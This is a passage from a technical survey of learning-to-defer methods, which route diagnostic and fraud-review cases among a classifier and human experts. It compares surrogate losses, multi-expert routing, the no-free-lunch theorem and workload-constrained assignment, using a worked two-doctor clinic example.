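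The weak point is the assumption that the doctors' errors are independent of the classifier's. A growth that looks partly like R1 to the classifier may well look like R1 to Dr R too, in which case Dr R will not guess evenly. If Dr R says R1 for three quarters of such growths, the 85% accuracy from asking Dr R alone falls to 60%. Adding Dr G's answer can restore it, unless Dr G is just as likely to see G1 in these rashes, in which case both answers together still give only 60%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about forecasting, where the gain from combining a person with a model depends heavily on how their errors correlate. On a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally meet the conditions for a gain, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

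### Choosing how many people to ask

A router can decide for each case whether to accept one answer as final or combine two. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a router with *M* experts has 2*M* + 1 options: use the classifier alone, defer to one expert, or combine the classifier's answer with one expert's through a small trained model. Training keeps coverage, the share of cases the classifier handles alone, near a target because the router would otherwise send almost every case to the experts.

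The largest gain came from simulated specialists. Three experts labelled photographs in 20 broad categories, and each was always right on six or seven of these and wrong half the time on the rest. Averaged over levels of coverage, the system scored 88.9%, while the best alternative, which combined the classifier with people picked at random, scored 81.2%. On datasets with real annotators, including pathologists and radiologists, the lead was about one to three points. These annotators differed in overall accuracy, and one of the three pathologists was right 99% of the time, so much of the task was finding the best person. In the simulations, adding a third expert clearly improved results because that expert's domain completed the set of categories, but further experts added little.

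Other methods consult several people on one case. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) ranks the possible deciders and asks the best *k* of them. A second version varies *k* from case to case. On two standard collections of small images, this version was more accurate than asking one decider or a fixed number, and its consultations cost less. But choosing the *k* highest individual scores could mean asking two people who know the same things. For example, if a patient may have a growth, asking a second doctor with the same knowledge as Dr R would add little.

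Mallela and colleagues instead select a group. They predict each person's answer from the confusion matrices, use these predictions to estimate which group is worth its cost, and only then ask the people in it. They tested this with real people's labels and deliberately weak classifiers, which were right on 56% of the photographs in one collection and 43% in another. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of existing methods, at a lower cost.

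Paat and Shen (2025) return to the list of plausible classes in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*. Every expert must choose from the list, and an algorithm picks whose answers to combine. In simulations based on real labels, this worked better than picking experts at random. But the algorithm needs an initial answer from each expert, so it improves the use of their answers more than it saves their time. Restricting the choices can help even with one doctor. If Dr R had to choose between R1 and G1, and chose them in the same ratio as before, the chance of being right would rise from 60% to about 74%. That is still below 85%, because Dr R could no longer answer R2 or G2, which would have pointed to a growth.

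### Handing a case on

A doctor who recognises that a case belongs to a colleague could pass it on. Suppose the patient split between R1 and G1 goes to Dr R first, and Dr R always recognises a growth. Half of such patients stay with Dr R and half move on to Dr G, so all of them see the right specialist. The clinic is right on 95% of these cases and uses an average of 1.5 consultations per patient.

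| What the clinic does with this patient | Chance of being right | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the classifier's answer | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts one doctor's answer | 60% | 1 |
| Has one doctor choose between R1 and G1 | 74% | 1 |
| Combines one doctor's answer with the classifier's probabilities | 85% | 1 |
| Combines both doctors' answers with the classifier's probabilities | 85% | 2 |
| Has the first doctor hand on every case outside their domain | 95% | 1.5 |

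If a consultation is counted as a tenth as bad as a mistake, handing the case on is still the best of these options, and asking both doctors is worse than asking one. How many second consultations the clinic can provide depends on its doctors' capacity, which a later section covers.

The last row assumes that Dr R can recognise a growth, but the earlier numbers do not. In those numbers, Dr R guesses among all four diagnoses when shown a growth and so calls half of the growths rashes, evidently without knowing that they are growths. The shortcut from the previous section, passing on only the cases that Dr R calls G1 or G2, would then catch half of the growths and get 71% of these patients right, which is worse than combining Dr R's answer with the classifier's probabilities. Before relying on referrals, a clinic should therefore measure how often each doctor recognises that a case should go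 to someone else, which an ordinary accuracy table does not record. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of choosing a sequence of experts to future work.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The clinic cannot rely on everyone's stated confidence as a substitute for the records, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider cases with two possible classes and any number of agents, human or machine, who each give a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule that turns these probabilities into an answer. They call the rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the population of cases. They prove that every reliable rule essentially follows the same agent all the time. The only real exception is a case on which another agent is completely certain.

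Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent all fail this very low standard. An invented group of fifteen patients, each with either a rash or a growth, shows how:

| Patients | Classifier's probability of a growth | Doctor's probability of a growth | Patients who have a growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
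| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated. Each gives ten patients a 90% chance of having a growth, and nine of them do. Each gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them do. Each agent alone is right on 12 of the 15 patients. They disagree about two patients, and following the more confident agent gives the wrong answer for both, which leaves only 11 right. Averaging the agents' probabilities gives 65% for each of those two patients, so it makes the same two errors.

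The proof generalises this. If a rule does not always follow the same agent, then for each agent, the rule contradicts that agent on some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues use that combination to build a population in which the rule does no better than any agent and strictly worse than the one it contradicts. They then merge these populations into one in which the rule does worse than every agent.

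If a record of earlier disagreements showed that patients like these two had rashes, a rule could answer "rash" whenever the agents disagreed and be right on 13 of the fifteen patients, more than either agent alone. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods of combining predictions either use agents whose predictions are independent or have learned from data how the predictions and outcomes are related. Their setting has neither advantage. They argue that nobody can generally ensure independence between a person and an algorithm, so the remaining option is to learn from data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to learning to defer, which trains on cases that show both the expert's answer and the truth. This training does not guarantee a gain, and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes it as unclear how to guarantee that a team will be more accurate than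 both the person and the model.

The exception for certainty is similar to deferring a case. Peng and colleagues suggest having one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. A doctor who is certain that a case is a growth can safely refer it, whatever the classifier's probabilities are. If the doctor is only 95% sure, referring it is no longer guaranteed to be safe, because the doctor's errors may fall on exactly the cases where the classifier disagrees.

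The clinic's class-based rule is only partly protected, because it assumes that a doctor's errors depend only on the class. The clinic's table compares each doctor with the truth, but it does not show how a doctor's errors vary with the classifier's uncertainty. The clinic could check the assumption by keeping a separate tally for patients when the classifier is unsure whether they have a rash or a growth. If Dr R labels far more than a quarter of the growths in that group as R1, the clinic should use the tally instead of the table for such patients.

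## Training the classifier and the router

To give each case to whoever is most likely to be right, a system needs the classifier's probabilities for the diagnoses and each expert's chance of being right. An accuracy table can supply the experts' chances, but most published systems train a neural network on past cases to produce both estimates. Such a network can learn differences within a class, like Dr R's trouble with treated rashes, but it can also go wrong in ways that a table cannot.

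### Together or one after the other

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two ways to train the classifier and the router. In *single-stage* training, both learn at the same time from one loss. In *two-stage* training, the developers train the classifier first and then keep it fixed while the router learns to choose among the classifier and the experts.

The main argument for training the classifier and router together is that the classifier can concentrate on cases that no expert handles well, as in Mozannar and Sontag's toy example. The arguments for training them in two stages are mostly practical. Cortes, Mao and colleagues point out in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) that strong models often exist already and that retraining them can cost too much. The training data may also be private, so that only the finished model is available.

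Another advantage of a fixed classifier for a team of specialists is that its skills don't depend on who was in the team during training. Suppose Dr G is away, and a classifier trained on its own correctly diagnoses 32 (40%) of the 80 difficult growths that Dr G normally takes. A jointly trained classifier that has neglected those growths can only guess, and gets 20 right. Suppose also that joint training gives one more correct answer per hundred on the 600 cases the classifier keeps, or six a day. Joint training then gives six more correct diagnoses a day than separate training when Dr G is at work, and six fewer when Dr G is away. It gives more correct diagnoses overall if Dr G is away less than half the time, but the additional errors on the days Dr G is away are all on patients with growths.

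### Losses for several experts

Hemmer and colleagues' 2022 method treats the classifier and the experts as a mixture. The router gives each member a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training combines all the members' answers using these weights and rewards the probability that the combination gives to the true class. After training, however, each case goes only to the member with the largest weight.

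That difference can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose 60% of a group of patients have R1 and 40% have G1, and that Dr R calls all of them R1 while Dr G calls all of them G1. The classifier is certain that each patient has R1. If the weights are 0.3 for the classifier, 0.3 for Dr R and 0.4 for Dr G, the combined prediction is 60% R1 and 40% G1. These are the true proportions, so no other weights could lower the loss. But Dr G has the largest weight and is right about only 40% of these patients.

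The mixture method therefore lacks *consistency*. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, always gives a system that makes as few errors as possible. The two losses that Verma and colleagues proposed are consistent.

The first extends *cross-entropy*, the usual training loss for classifiers, by treating every class and every expert as an option in one large classification problem. The network gives each option a probability *q*, and these add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

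$$-\log q_y \;-\! \sum_{j:\, m_j = y} \log q_{\text{expert } j},$$

so the true class gets credit, and so does every expert who was right. Write *A<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) for expert *j*'s chance of being right on case *x*. When the loss is as low as possible, the probabilities are

$$q_k = \frac{p_k(x)}{1 + \sum_i A_i(x)}, \qquad q_{\text{expert } j} = \frac{A_j(x)}{1 + \sum_i A_i(x)}.$$

For the patient with classifier probabilities of 50% for R1, 40% for R2 and 5% for each growth, Dr R's chance of being right was 0.88 and Dr G's was 0.32, so the divisor is 2.20. R1 then scores 0.23, R2 0.18, each growth 0.02, Dr R 0.40 and Dr G 0.15. Dr R has the highest score and gets the patient. The division doesn't change the order of the options, so the loss is consistent.

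The second loss, *one-vs-all*, trains a separate yes-or-no prediction for each option, such as whether the case is R1 or whether Dr R will be right. An expert's score is then a direct estimate of that expert's chance of being right. With cross-entropy, the system has to undo the division to get this estimate. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the result can fall outside the valid range for a probability.

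### Guarantees for models with limits

Real models cannot represent every rule, and training never quite reaches the lowest possible loss. Mao and colleagues therefore study two further guarantees. The first is that minimising the loss over a limited set of systems will find one that makes no errors, if the set contains one. Neither of Verma and colleagues' losses guarantees this. The second is a bound on how many extra errors the system can make when training stops short of the lowest loss.

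Mao and colleagues' single-stage loss has both. When a decision is scored only on whether it is wrong, one version of this loss is 1 minus the total probability the model gives to the true class and to all the experts who were right. If the model is flexible enough, its error rate exceeds the lowest possible by at most n times the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible, where n is the number of classes plus the number of experts. The clinic has four diagnoses and two doctors, so training that ends within 0.01 of the lowest loss gives an error rate within six percentage points of the best possible.

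The guarantees for two-stage training with more than two deciders assume that at most one decider is right on any case. The clinic does not meet this condition. Dr G guesses a quarter of rashes correctly, so if the doctors' errors are independent, both are right on about 24% of rashes, and the classifier may be right as well. The method may still work in the clinic, but the guarantees do not cover it.

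Mao and colleagues' single-stage loss can reach zero on a case when all the probability is on an expert who is right, even if the classifier has learned nothing about that case. Cross-entropy rewards probability on the true class in every case, so it always gives the classifier some training signal. With the single-stage loss, the classifier is therefore more likely to neglect Dr G's growths, which matters when Dr G is absent.

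Their experiments are at least consistent with this. One used two simulated experts who each knew a different 30% of the classes perfectly, and neither specialised in the remaining 40%. On photographs of house-number digits, accuracy was 96.1% with the new loss, 95.9% with Verma and colleagues' method and 95.8% with an earlier method by Mao and colleagues. But coverage, the share of cases the classifier handled itself, was 27% with the new loss, 65% with Verma and colleagues' method and 79% with Mao and colleagues'. Comparing only the accuracies would therefore hide a large difference in the share of cases sent to the experts, which ranged from 21% to 73%.

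### When more experts make the classifier worse

Adding an expert cannot lower the accuracy of the best possible system, since the router can send that expert no cases. But Liu and colleagues found that adding one can still make a trained system much worse, because the classifier *underfits*: it fails to learn patterns it could have learned from the same data.

They blame the divisor in the cross-entropy formula. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the most likely breed has a probability of 0.6. Four dog experts are available, one of whom is right 88% of the time on this breed and the others 75%. Then the steps are:

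1. The experts' accuracies add up to 0.88 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.13.
2. The divisor is therefore 4.13, and the breed's score falls from 0.6 to 0.145.
3. With 20 such experts, the accuracies add up to 15.13 and the score falls to 0.037.

If the second most likely breed had a probability of 0.3, its gap from the first would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 7 with four experts and 2 with twenty. The order is still correct, so the loss remains consistent, but a small error in the learned scores can now reverse the order.

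The proposed remedy is PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". For each training case, it still gives credit to the true class, but of the experts who were right, it credits only the one the router currently scores highest. If no expert was right, only the true class gets credit. The divisor becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it cannot exceed 2, however large the team.

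Choosing only among experts who were right keeps the loss from jumping when the scores change slightly, which training by small adjustments requires. If the loss instead took the router's highest-scoring expert and gave credit only if that expert was right, it would jump whenever a small change in the scores replaced a top expert who was right with one who was wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested both losses on ImageNet with their simulated dog experts, whose specialities did not overlap. The table shows the percentage of all test pictures that the system got wrong.

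| Dog experts | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| 8 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| 12 | 46.4 | 41.5 | 57.7 | 42.5 |
| 16 | 47.0 | 41.4 | 62.2 | 42.2 |
| 20 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 42.3 |

PiCCE clearly prevents the decline, but it brings little improvement as the team grows from four to twenty experts. Liu and colleagues compared it only with other joint methods. The obvious missing comparison is with two-stage training, in which the classifier is trained first and then fixed, so the experts cannot cause it to underfit.

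The effect was smaller with real people. For the MiceBone dataset, eight professional annotators each sorted every microscope image of collagen fibres into one of three classes. Going from two annotators to eight raised the error from 15.2% to 16.7% with cross-entropy and from 14.9% to 16.7% with one-vs-all. With PiCCE, the error fell from 15.2% to 13.4% and from 14.1% to 13.0%, respectively. With cross-entropy, the annotators also received more of the cases as the team grew, and coverage fell from 61% to 44%.

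Results were more mixed on Chaoyang, a collection of colon tissue images. Only two of its experts were real pathologists, and the other two to six were simulated. As the team grew from two to eight, cross-entropy's error rose from 1.3% to 3.4% without PiCCE and from 1.2% to 2.0% with it. One-vs-all's error rose from 1.5% to 2.5% without PiCCE but fell from 1.5% to 1.0% with it.

### Does this happen with disjoint experts?

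The dog experts are not strictly disjoint, because they are still fairly good on one another's breeds. Liu and colleagues give the accuracy on an expert's own breeds as 88% in their appendix and 85% in a figure caption, but the difference hardly changes the sum. If the experts instead guessed among all 1,000 classes outside their own breeds, the accuracies of 20 experts would add up to about 0.90. The likely breed would score about 0.32 with either four or twenty experts, so the flattening would hardly grow as experts were added. This is an inference from the formula, since Liu and colleagues did not test such experts.

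In the clinic, each extra doctor who guesses on a case adds 0.25 to the divisor, while an extra doctor with Dr R's skills would add 0.95 on every rash. The scores are therefore flattened most when experts have the same skills.

However, the formula does not fully explain the results. Dogs make up 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about 12% of the test pictures. Error with one-vs-all rose by almost 21 points, so at least 8 of those points must come from pictures without dogs, on which the experts only guess and the divisor stays near 1. Performance also fell most with one-vs-all, even though it scores each option separately and its ideal scores therefore involve no division.

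Montreuil and colleagues identify another mechanism for cross-entropy. A training case on which six of eight experts are right has seven times the influence on the network that it would have in ordinary training, because the correct class and all six experts get credit. With 20 dog experts, a dog picture would count about 16 times, giving dogs roughly two thirds of the total influence, which could harm the classifier on everything else. This mechanism does not explain one-vs-all, which corrects each expert's score separately. One possibility is that the class scores and expert scores share most of a network, and predicting whether each of 20 dog experts is right leaves less of it for the classes.

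### What PiCCE gives up

PiCCE is consistent if, for each case, adding the best expert to any group raises the chance that at least one member is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition can fail when the best expert is a generalist.

Suppose the clinic hires a generalist who is right in 70% of cases of every diagnosis, and a patient is equally likely to have R1 or G1. The generalist is the best choice, because Dr R and Dr G are each right for 60% of such patients. But if the doctors' errors are independent for a given diagnosis, adding Dr G to Dr R gives a 96% chance that at least one is right, while adding the generalist gives only 88%. The condition therefore fails. Calculating the loss for every ranking of the three doctors shows that the cross-entropy version of PiCCE has its lowest loss when a specialist is ranked first, so even with unlimited data it would send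 the patient to a doctor with a 60% chance of being right. The generalist would have to be right about 72% of the time to be ranked first.

PiCCE's scores for the other experts are also misleading if the first choice is away. Suppose two doctors are right on 90% and 85% of one kind of case, with independent errors. With the one-vs-all version, their ideal scores are 90% and 8.5%, because the second doctor gets credit only when the first is wrong. If the first doctor is away, a system that relies on these scores will treat the second as almost useless and may use the classifier's answer instead.

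Montreuil and colleagues raise a related objection. In the cross-entropy version, training lowers the score of an expert who was right but did not have the highest score. One expert's small initial lead can therefore grow until another good expert, particularly one with a rare speciality, almost never gets a case. This matters less for Dr R and Dr G, who are seldom both right, than for experts with overlapping domains.

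Their alternative separates the two kinds of estimate. One part of the network gives class probabilities that add up to 1, and each expert has a separate output that estimates their chance of being right, trained on every answer that expert gave. If Dr G is away, the system can drop Dr G's score and compare the rest without adjusting them. They report that, on three datasets, theirs was the only method they tried that stayed stable as the team grew, preserved rare specialists, and beat a standalone classifier every time.

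### When one expert is best for most cases

Two-stage training protects the classifier, but the router can still fail to learn when to use a specialist who is rarely needed. Cortes and colleagues compare this to a classifier trained on few examples of a rare class. Training minimises the average loss, which is already fairly low if the router always chooses the most useful expert. The few cases that another expert should handle also provide little evidence about where that expert's domain begins. In the clinic, a router that had learned only to choose Dr R would get no benefit from Dr G.

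The usual remedies for rare classes are to repeat their examples or give them more weight. Cortes and colleagues object that this trains the system for a different mix of cases from the one it will meet. Their own method, MILD, instead changes how far ahead each decider's score must be. If *f*(*x*, *k*) is the router's score for decider *k* on case *x*, the loss for a case that should go to *k* is

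$$\log \sum_{k'} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(x,k') - f(x,k)}{\rho_k}\right).$$

A case counts towards *k* in proportion to the other deciders' costs on it, so with two doctors and no fees, a case that only Dr G gets right counts only for Dr G. The number *ρ<sub>k</sub>* is larger for a decider who is often the best choice. The theory suggests making it roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of cases belonging to that decider. With a 90 to 10 split, *ρ* is about twice as large for the dominant expert, whose score must then lead by about twice as much to reach the same loss. Missing a case that belongs to the rare specialist raises the loss more steeply.

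None of the experts in the tests were people. One test used three simulated experts who were perfect on 70%, 20% and 10% of the classes, with no overlap, and guessed on the rest. On the house-number digits, MILD had an error of 2.5%, compared with 4.7% for an existing two-stage method.

A more extreme test used two experts, one for 90% of the classes and one for 10%. The existing method sent the second expert only about 2% of cases and had an overall error rate of 7.8% to 8.8%, depending on the dataset. MILD sent the second expert 8% to 10% of cases and had an error rate of 0.9% to 1.9%. Cortes and colleagues describe these experts as networks trained mainly on their own classes. That description is hard to reconcile with the 1.9% error rate, which was on a collection of photographs in 100 classes. In another of their tests, a similar team of three trained networks had a 43% error rate on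 the same collection. The 1.9% figure would make more sense if the two experts were perfect on their own classes.

They also routed school mathematics and history questions among three language models of different sizes. The largest was the best choice for 82% of questions, but the existing method sent it 99.6%. MILD sent it 83%, but the error fell only from 43.8% to 42.5%, a small change given that results varied by about eight points between runs. The gain was clearer when larger models had higher fees: the average combined total of errors and fees fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

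MILD can send each expert about the right number of cases and still send many cases to the wrong expert. In the test with three simulated experts, which used photographs in 200 classes, the existing method gave the rarest specialist 0.04% of the cases. MILD gave that expert 10.1%, almost exactly the correct share, and the other two shares were also within a percentage point of the ideal. The system still got 33.7% of the photographs wrong, compared with 34.9% under the existing method. Each photograph had an expert who was always right about it, so nearly all of these errors came from choosing the wrong expert.

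## Fitting the allocation to the experts' capacity

A router that always picks the right expert can still overload that expert, because it compares the deciders' chances of being correct on each case without considering how many cases each has already received. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one person is more reliable than everybody else on every case, that person gets all the cases.

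Suppose each of the clinic's doctors can read 200 cases a day. Perfect routing still sends 320 rashes to Dr R and 80 growths to Dr G. Dr R falls 120 cases further behind every day, while Dr G has time for 120 more. After five days, 600 patients with rashes are waiting, which is three days' work for Dr R. Cortes and colleagues say that in many real settings a few experts are favoured for most cases, so the clinic's problem is unlikely to be rare.

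### A price for each expert's time

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, work out the best rule when each decider should receive a fixed share of the cases. It differs from the unlimited rule in only one way. Before comparing the deciders, the router subtracts a constant from each one's chance of being right:

$$\text{choose the decider } j \text{ with the largest } A_j(x) - \lambda_j.$$

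Here *A<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is decider *j*'s chance of being right on case *x*, and *λ<sub>j</sub>* is a *shadow price*, which reflects how much the team would gain if *j* could take one more case.

Suppose the clinic's classifier would be right on 60% of the rashes it now defers, and can take back any number of them. Each rash that Dr R has no time to read then loses the clinic an average of 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 correct diagnoses. If Dr R worked an extra hour and read another 25 rashes, the clinic would gain almost nine correct diagnoses. An extra hour from Dr G would add none, because Dr G already has time to spare.

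The clinic can also use the price to choose which rashes to give back to the classifier when some are harder than others. Suppose the classifier would be right on 80% of the easier half and 40% of the harder half. Dr R's price is then 0.15, and Dr R reads all 160 harder rashes and 40 of the easier ones. The classifier takes back the other 120 easier rashes and gets 96 right, compared with 72 if the clinic had picked 120 rashes at random.

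Charging a fee for each expert sets this price by hand, and the fee can be hard to get right. If all the rashes are alike, a fee of 0.34 sends all 320 to Dr R and a fee of 0.36 sends none. At exactly 0.35, Dr R and the alternative score equally, so the clinic needs another rule to decide which 200 stay with Dr R.

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, had similar trouble controlling coverage, the share of cases the classifier keeps. They report that both fees and a penalty for missing a coverage target were very sensitive to the target. For a target of 20% on a collection of photographs, a penalty weight of 1 gave 0% coverage and a weight of 50 gave 100%. Narrowing the range step by step did not find a weight that worked. Alves and colleagues also object that a fee fixed during training cannot adjust to a team whose members work different shifts and take days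 off.

Wu and colleagues' method adjusts each decider's penalty as cases are assigned. Each decider has a counter that starts at zero. If the target is an even split between two deciders, a decider's counter rises by half a point for each case it gets and falls by half a point, though never below zero, for each case the other gets. The router then subtracts half of the counter from the decider's estimated chance of being right.

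If the target were an even split, the clinic's first three rashes of the morning would go to Dr R. Dr R's score for the fourth would then be 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, below Dr G's 0.25, so Dr G would get that rash and would have to guess. The counter keeps the shares close to the target even when the target doesn't suit the doctors' skills.

In tests on tabular data, text and images, this method made fewer errors than a random split with the same shares. Most of the deciders were models, but one test paired a human annotator with a neural network. A router that relied only on its current estimates did about as well as one that deliberately tried uncertain choices, probably because guaranteed shares meant every decider kept receiving cases and producing evidence. Guaranteed shares also keep a router from dropping an expert after a few unlucky results, though in the clinic every hundred rashes sent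 to Dr G would cause 70 extra mistakes.

### Assigning a batch at once

A hard limit creates a further problem for a router that handles cases in order of arrival. Suppose Dr R, who has a 95% chance of diagnosing either case correctly, has time for one more rash today and two patients arrive. The classifier has a 90% chance of being right about the first and a 50% chance for the second. If Dr R takes the first, the clinic can expect 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 correct diagnoses. If Dr R takes the second, it can expect 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85. The router can find the better arrangement only if it compares both patients before assigning either.

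Alves and colleagues build their method, DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework"), around this idea. The first of its three parts is a classifier, which they train on its own.

The second part is a single model for the whole team. It uses the features of a case and the identity of an expert to estimate the chance that the expert will be right on that case. Each past case with one expert's answer gives one training example, so two people never need to label the same case. The model can also use one person's mistakes to help predict another's, which is valuable when each person's record is short.

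The third part is the assigner. It takes all the cases from one period, such as a day, and looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions:

$$\max_{Z}\ \sum_i \sum_j \hat P(\text{correct} \mid x_i, j)\, Z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i Z_{ij} = H_j, \qquad \sum_j Z_{ij} = 1.$$

*Z<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if case *i* goes to decider *j* and 0 otherwise. The first condition gives each expert *j* exactly *H<sub>j</sub>* cases, and the second gives each case exactly one decider. A manager can change the numbers *H<sub>j</sub>* every morning without retraining anything.

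The paper prints this objective with "arg min", which would select the assignment with the fewest expected correct decisions. This is evidently a slip, because the aim stated in the surrounding text is to maximise correctness.

The researchers used CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver from Google, and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. The task as shown here is a transportation problem, which standard methods can solve exactly and quickly. A general solver becomes more useful when a team adds complicated rules, such as requiring certain cases to go to the same person.

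Alves and colleagues also want to allow for some errors costing more than others. Missing a fraud, for example, costs much more than turning away an honest applicant. They give costlier cases more weight when they train the classifier and the team model, which leads to the right choice for any single case. But when cases compete for the same analyst, the assigner should also favour those with more at stake. The published objective doesn't do this, because it weights every case equally. At the paper's central cost ratio, where a missed fraud costs as much as about 17.5 false alarms, an application with a 50% chance of fraud has about seven times as much at stake as one with a 2% chance.

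### The fraud test

The test used a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the dataset. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and a team of one classifier and nine simulated analysts reviewed only those. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and the screening model's score, which is more realistic than simulating experts who know some classes perfectly and guess on the rest. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst.

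Combining two alert rates with three cost ratios gave six scenarios, each with a new team and 25 runs. In a fifth of the runs, the nine analysts and the classifier each had to take exactly a tenth of the cases. In the others, their required shares varied around a tenth.

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In the scenario with the central cost ratio and the lower alert rate, the cost per 100 cases, counting a missed fraud as 1, was:

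| Method | Cost of errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |
| One-vs-all, passing overflow to the next-best analyst | 3.63 |
| Random assignment with the same shares | 4.0 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |

DeCCaF was significantly better than one-vs-all, the second of Verma and colleagues' methods, in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it beat one-vs-all in 52% of runs and random assignment in 56%, so the results were inconclusive. That scenario had the lower alert rate and the lowest penalty for false alarms, and its team model was no better than chance at distinguishing the analysts' correct decisions from their incorrect ones.

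The researchers conclude that modelling the team jointly helps. Their test doesn't fully show this, because the two methods also assigned cases differently. DeCCaF used one model for the whole team and assigned all the cases together, while one-vs-all used a separate model for each analyst and sent a case to the next-best analyst when the best had no room. The two kinds of model were about equally good at ranking decisions by their chance of being correct, so much of DeCCaF's gain may have come from assigning the cases together. Assigning cases the same way with the one-vs-all scores would have separated the two effects.

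The fixed shares limit how far the result applies in practice. The classifier could have taken any number of cases at almost no cost, but the test held it to about a tenth of them so that the assigner would have to use every analyst. Alves and colleagues note that a user can replace the exact shares with maximums.

### Limits on shares during training

Nguyen and colleagues build the limits into the training of the router instead. They set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that each decider should receive. They also allow for missing expert labels, using *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way of fitting a model to incomplete data. Training repeats these steps:

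1. For each training case, the current networks estimate how every expert who did not label it would have answered.
2. The system combines these estimates with the real answers and the true class to work out how suitable each decider is for the case, as probabilities that add up to 1.
3. If the average probabilities break the limits, the system changes them as little as possible until they comply.
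4. The router learns to reproduce the adjusted probabilities, and the networks that imitate the experts learn from the real and estimated answers.

The adjustment in the third step multiplies each decider's probability by a factor that is the same for every case, then rescales the results so they add up to 1 again. An overused decider gets a small factor. Multiplying a probability by a factor is the same as subtracting a constant from its logarithm, so the limits again act as a penalty, which the system calculates itself.

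The method coped well with missing labels. On colon tissue images from the Chaoyang collection, with two pathologists and half of their labels missing, its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 90.0%, compared with 88.1% for the best alternative. The alternatives included Hemmer and colleagues' approach, which fills in the missing labels first and then trains the router. One drawback of the method is that each expert needs a separate network. With eight experts, training took 12.8 GPU-hours, compared with 4.4 for the simplest alternative.

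The limits apply to groups of training cases. Once in use, the router routes each case without counting how many each expert has already received, so a sudden run of rashes could still overload Dr R. In one test with a target of even shares, the two pathologists received 24.9% and 20.4% of the cases. DeCCaF's limits, by contrast, hold exactly in every batch.

### What even shares cost

Nguyen and colleagues used their limits to measure how much accuracy a team loses when it shares the work evenly. One comparison included all three Chaoyang pathologists, whose individual accuracies were 91%, 87% and 99%, and the classifier, whose accuracy was 82%. The table shows the share of all cases that each received.

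| | First pathologist | Second pathologist | Third pathologist | Classifier | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on the pathologists | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.42% |
| Even shares | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.35% |

Without workload limits, the third pathologist received 46% of all cases, or more than 60% of the deferred ones. Distributing the work more evenly lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a second comparison that excluded the third pathologist, accuracy was 90.13% with no limits and 89.69% with roughly even shares.

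These pathologists can substitute for one another. In the first comparison, about 20% of all cases moved away from the third pathologist and accuracy fell by about 1.1 points, which is five or six extra errors per hundred cases moved. The individual accuracies should be read with some caution because the true labels came from a majority vote among the same three people, as in Keswani and colleagues' closed pipelines.

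Even shares gave higher accuracy on MiceBone, a set of collagen images labelled by eight professional annotators. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the annotators' accuracies differed between the training and test images, so a router without limits relied too heavily on whoever had done best in training. With complete labels, it favoured an annotator who was right on 86.59% of the training images but only 84.45% of the test images, while a colleague who scored 86.54% in training scored 87.56% in the test. A difference of 0.05 points on about 5,800 training images is far too small to show who is better. When experts are this similar and their records can't be used to rank them, spreading the work avoids relying too heavily on the wrong one.

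Nguyen and colleagues conclude from these results that dividing the work evenly among all the human experts is better in practice. They add that overwork might make the best expert less accurate. This advice fits their pathologists and annotators, but it would be harmful in the clinic.

If each doctor can take at most 200 cases, Dr R gets 190 of 200 rashes right and Dr G gets 76 of 80 growths right. The result then depends on who takes the other 120 rashes.

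| Who takes the 120 surplus rashes | How many of them are right | Total right out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr R, if there were no limit | 114 | 380 |
| Dr G, after training to 80% accuracy on rashes | 96 | 362 |
| The classifier, which is right on 60% | 72 | 338 |
| Dr G, without training | 30 | 296 |

The last row shows the results with even shares. The clinic makes 84 fewer correct diagnoses a day, a drop of 21 percentage points on the deferred cases, and every additional mistake is on a patient with a rash. For each hundred cases moved, the clinic makes 70 extra errors, over ten times as many as the Chaoyang team.

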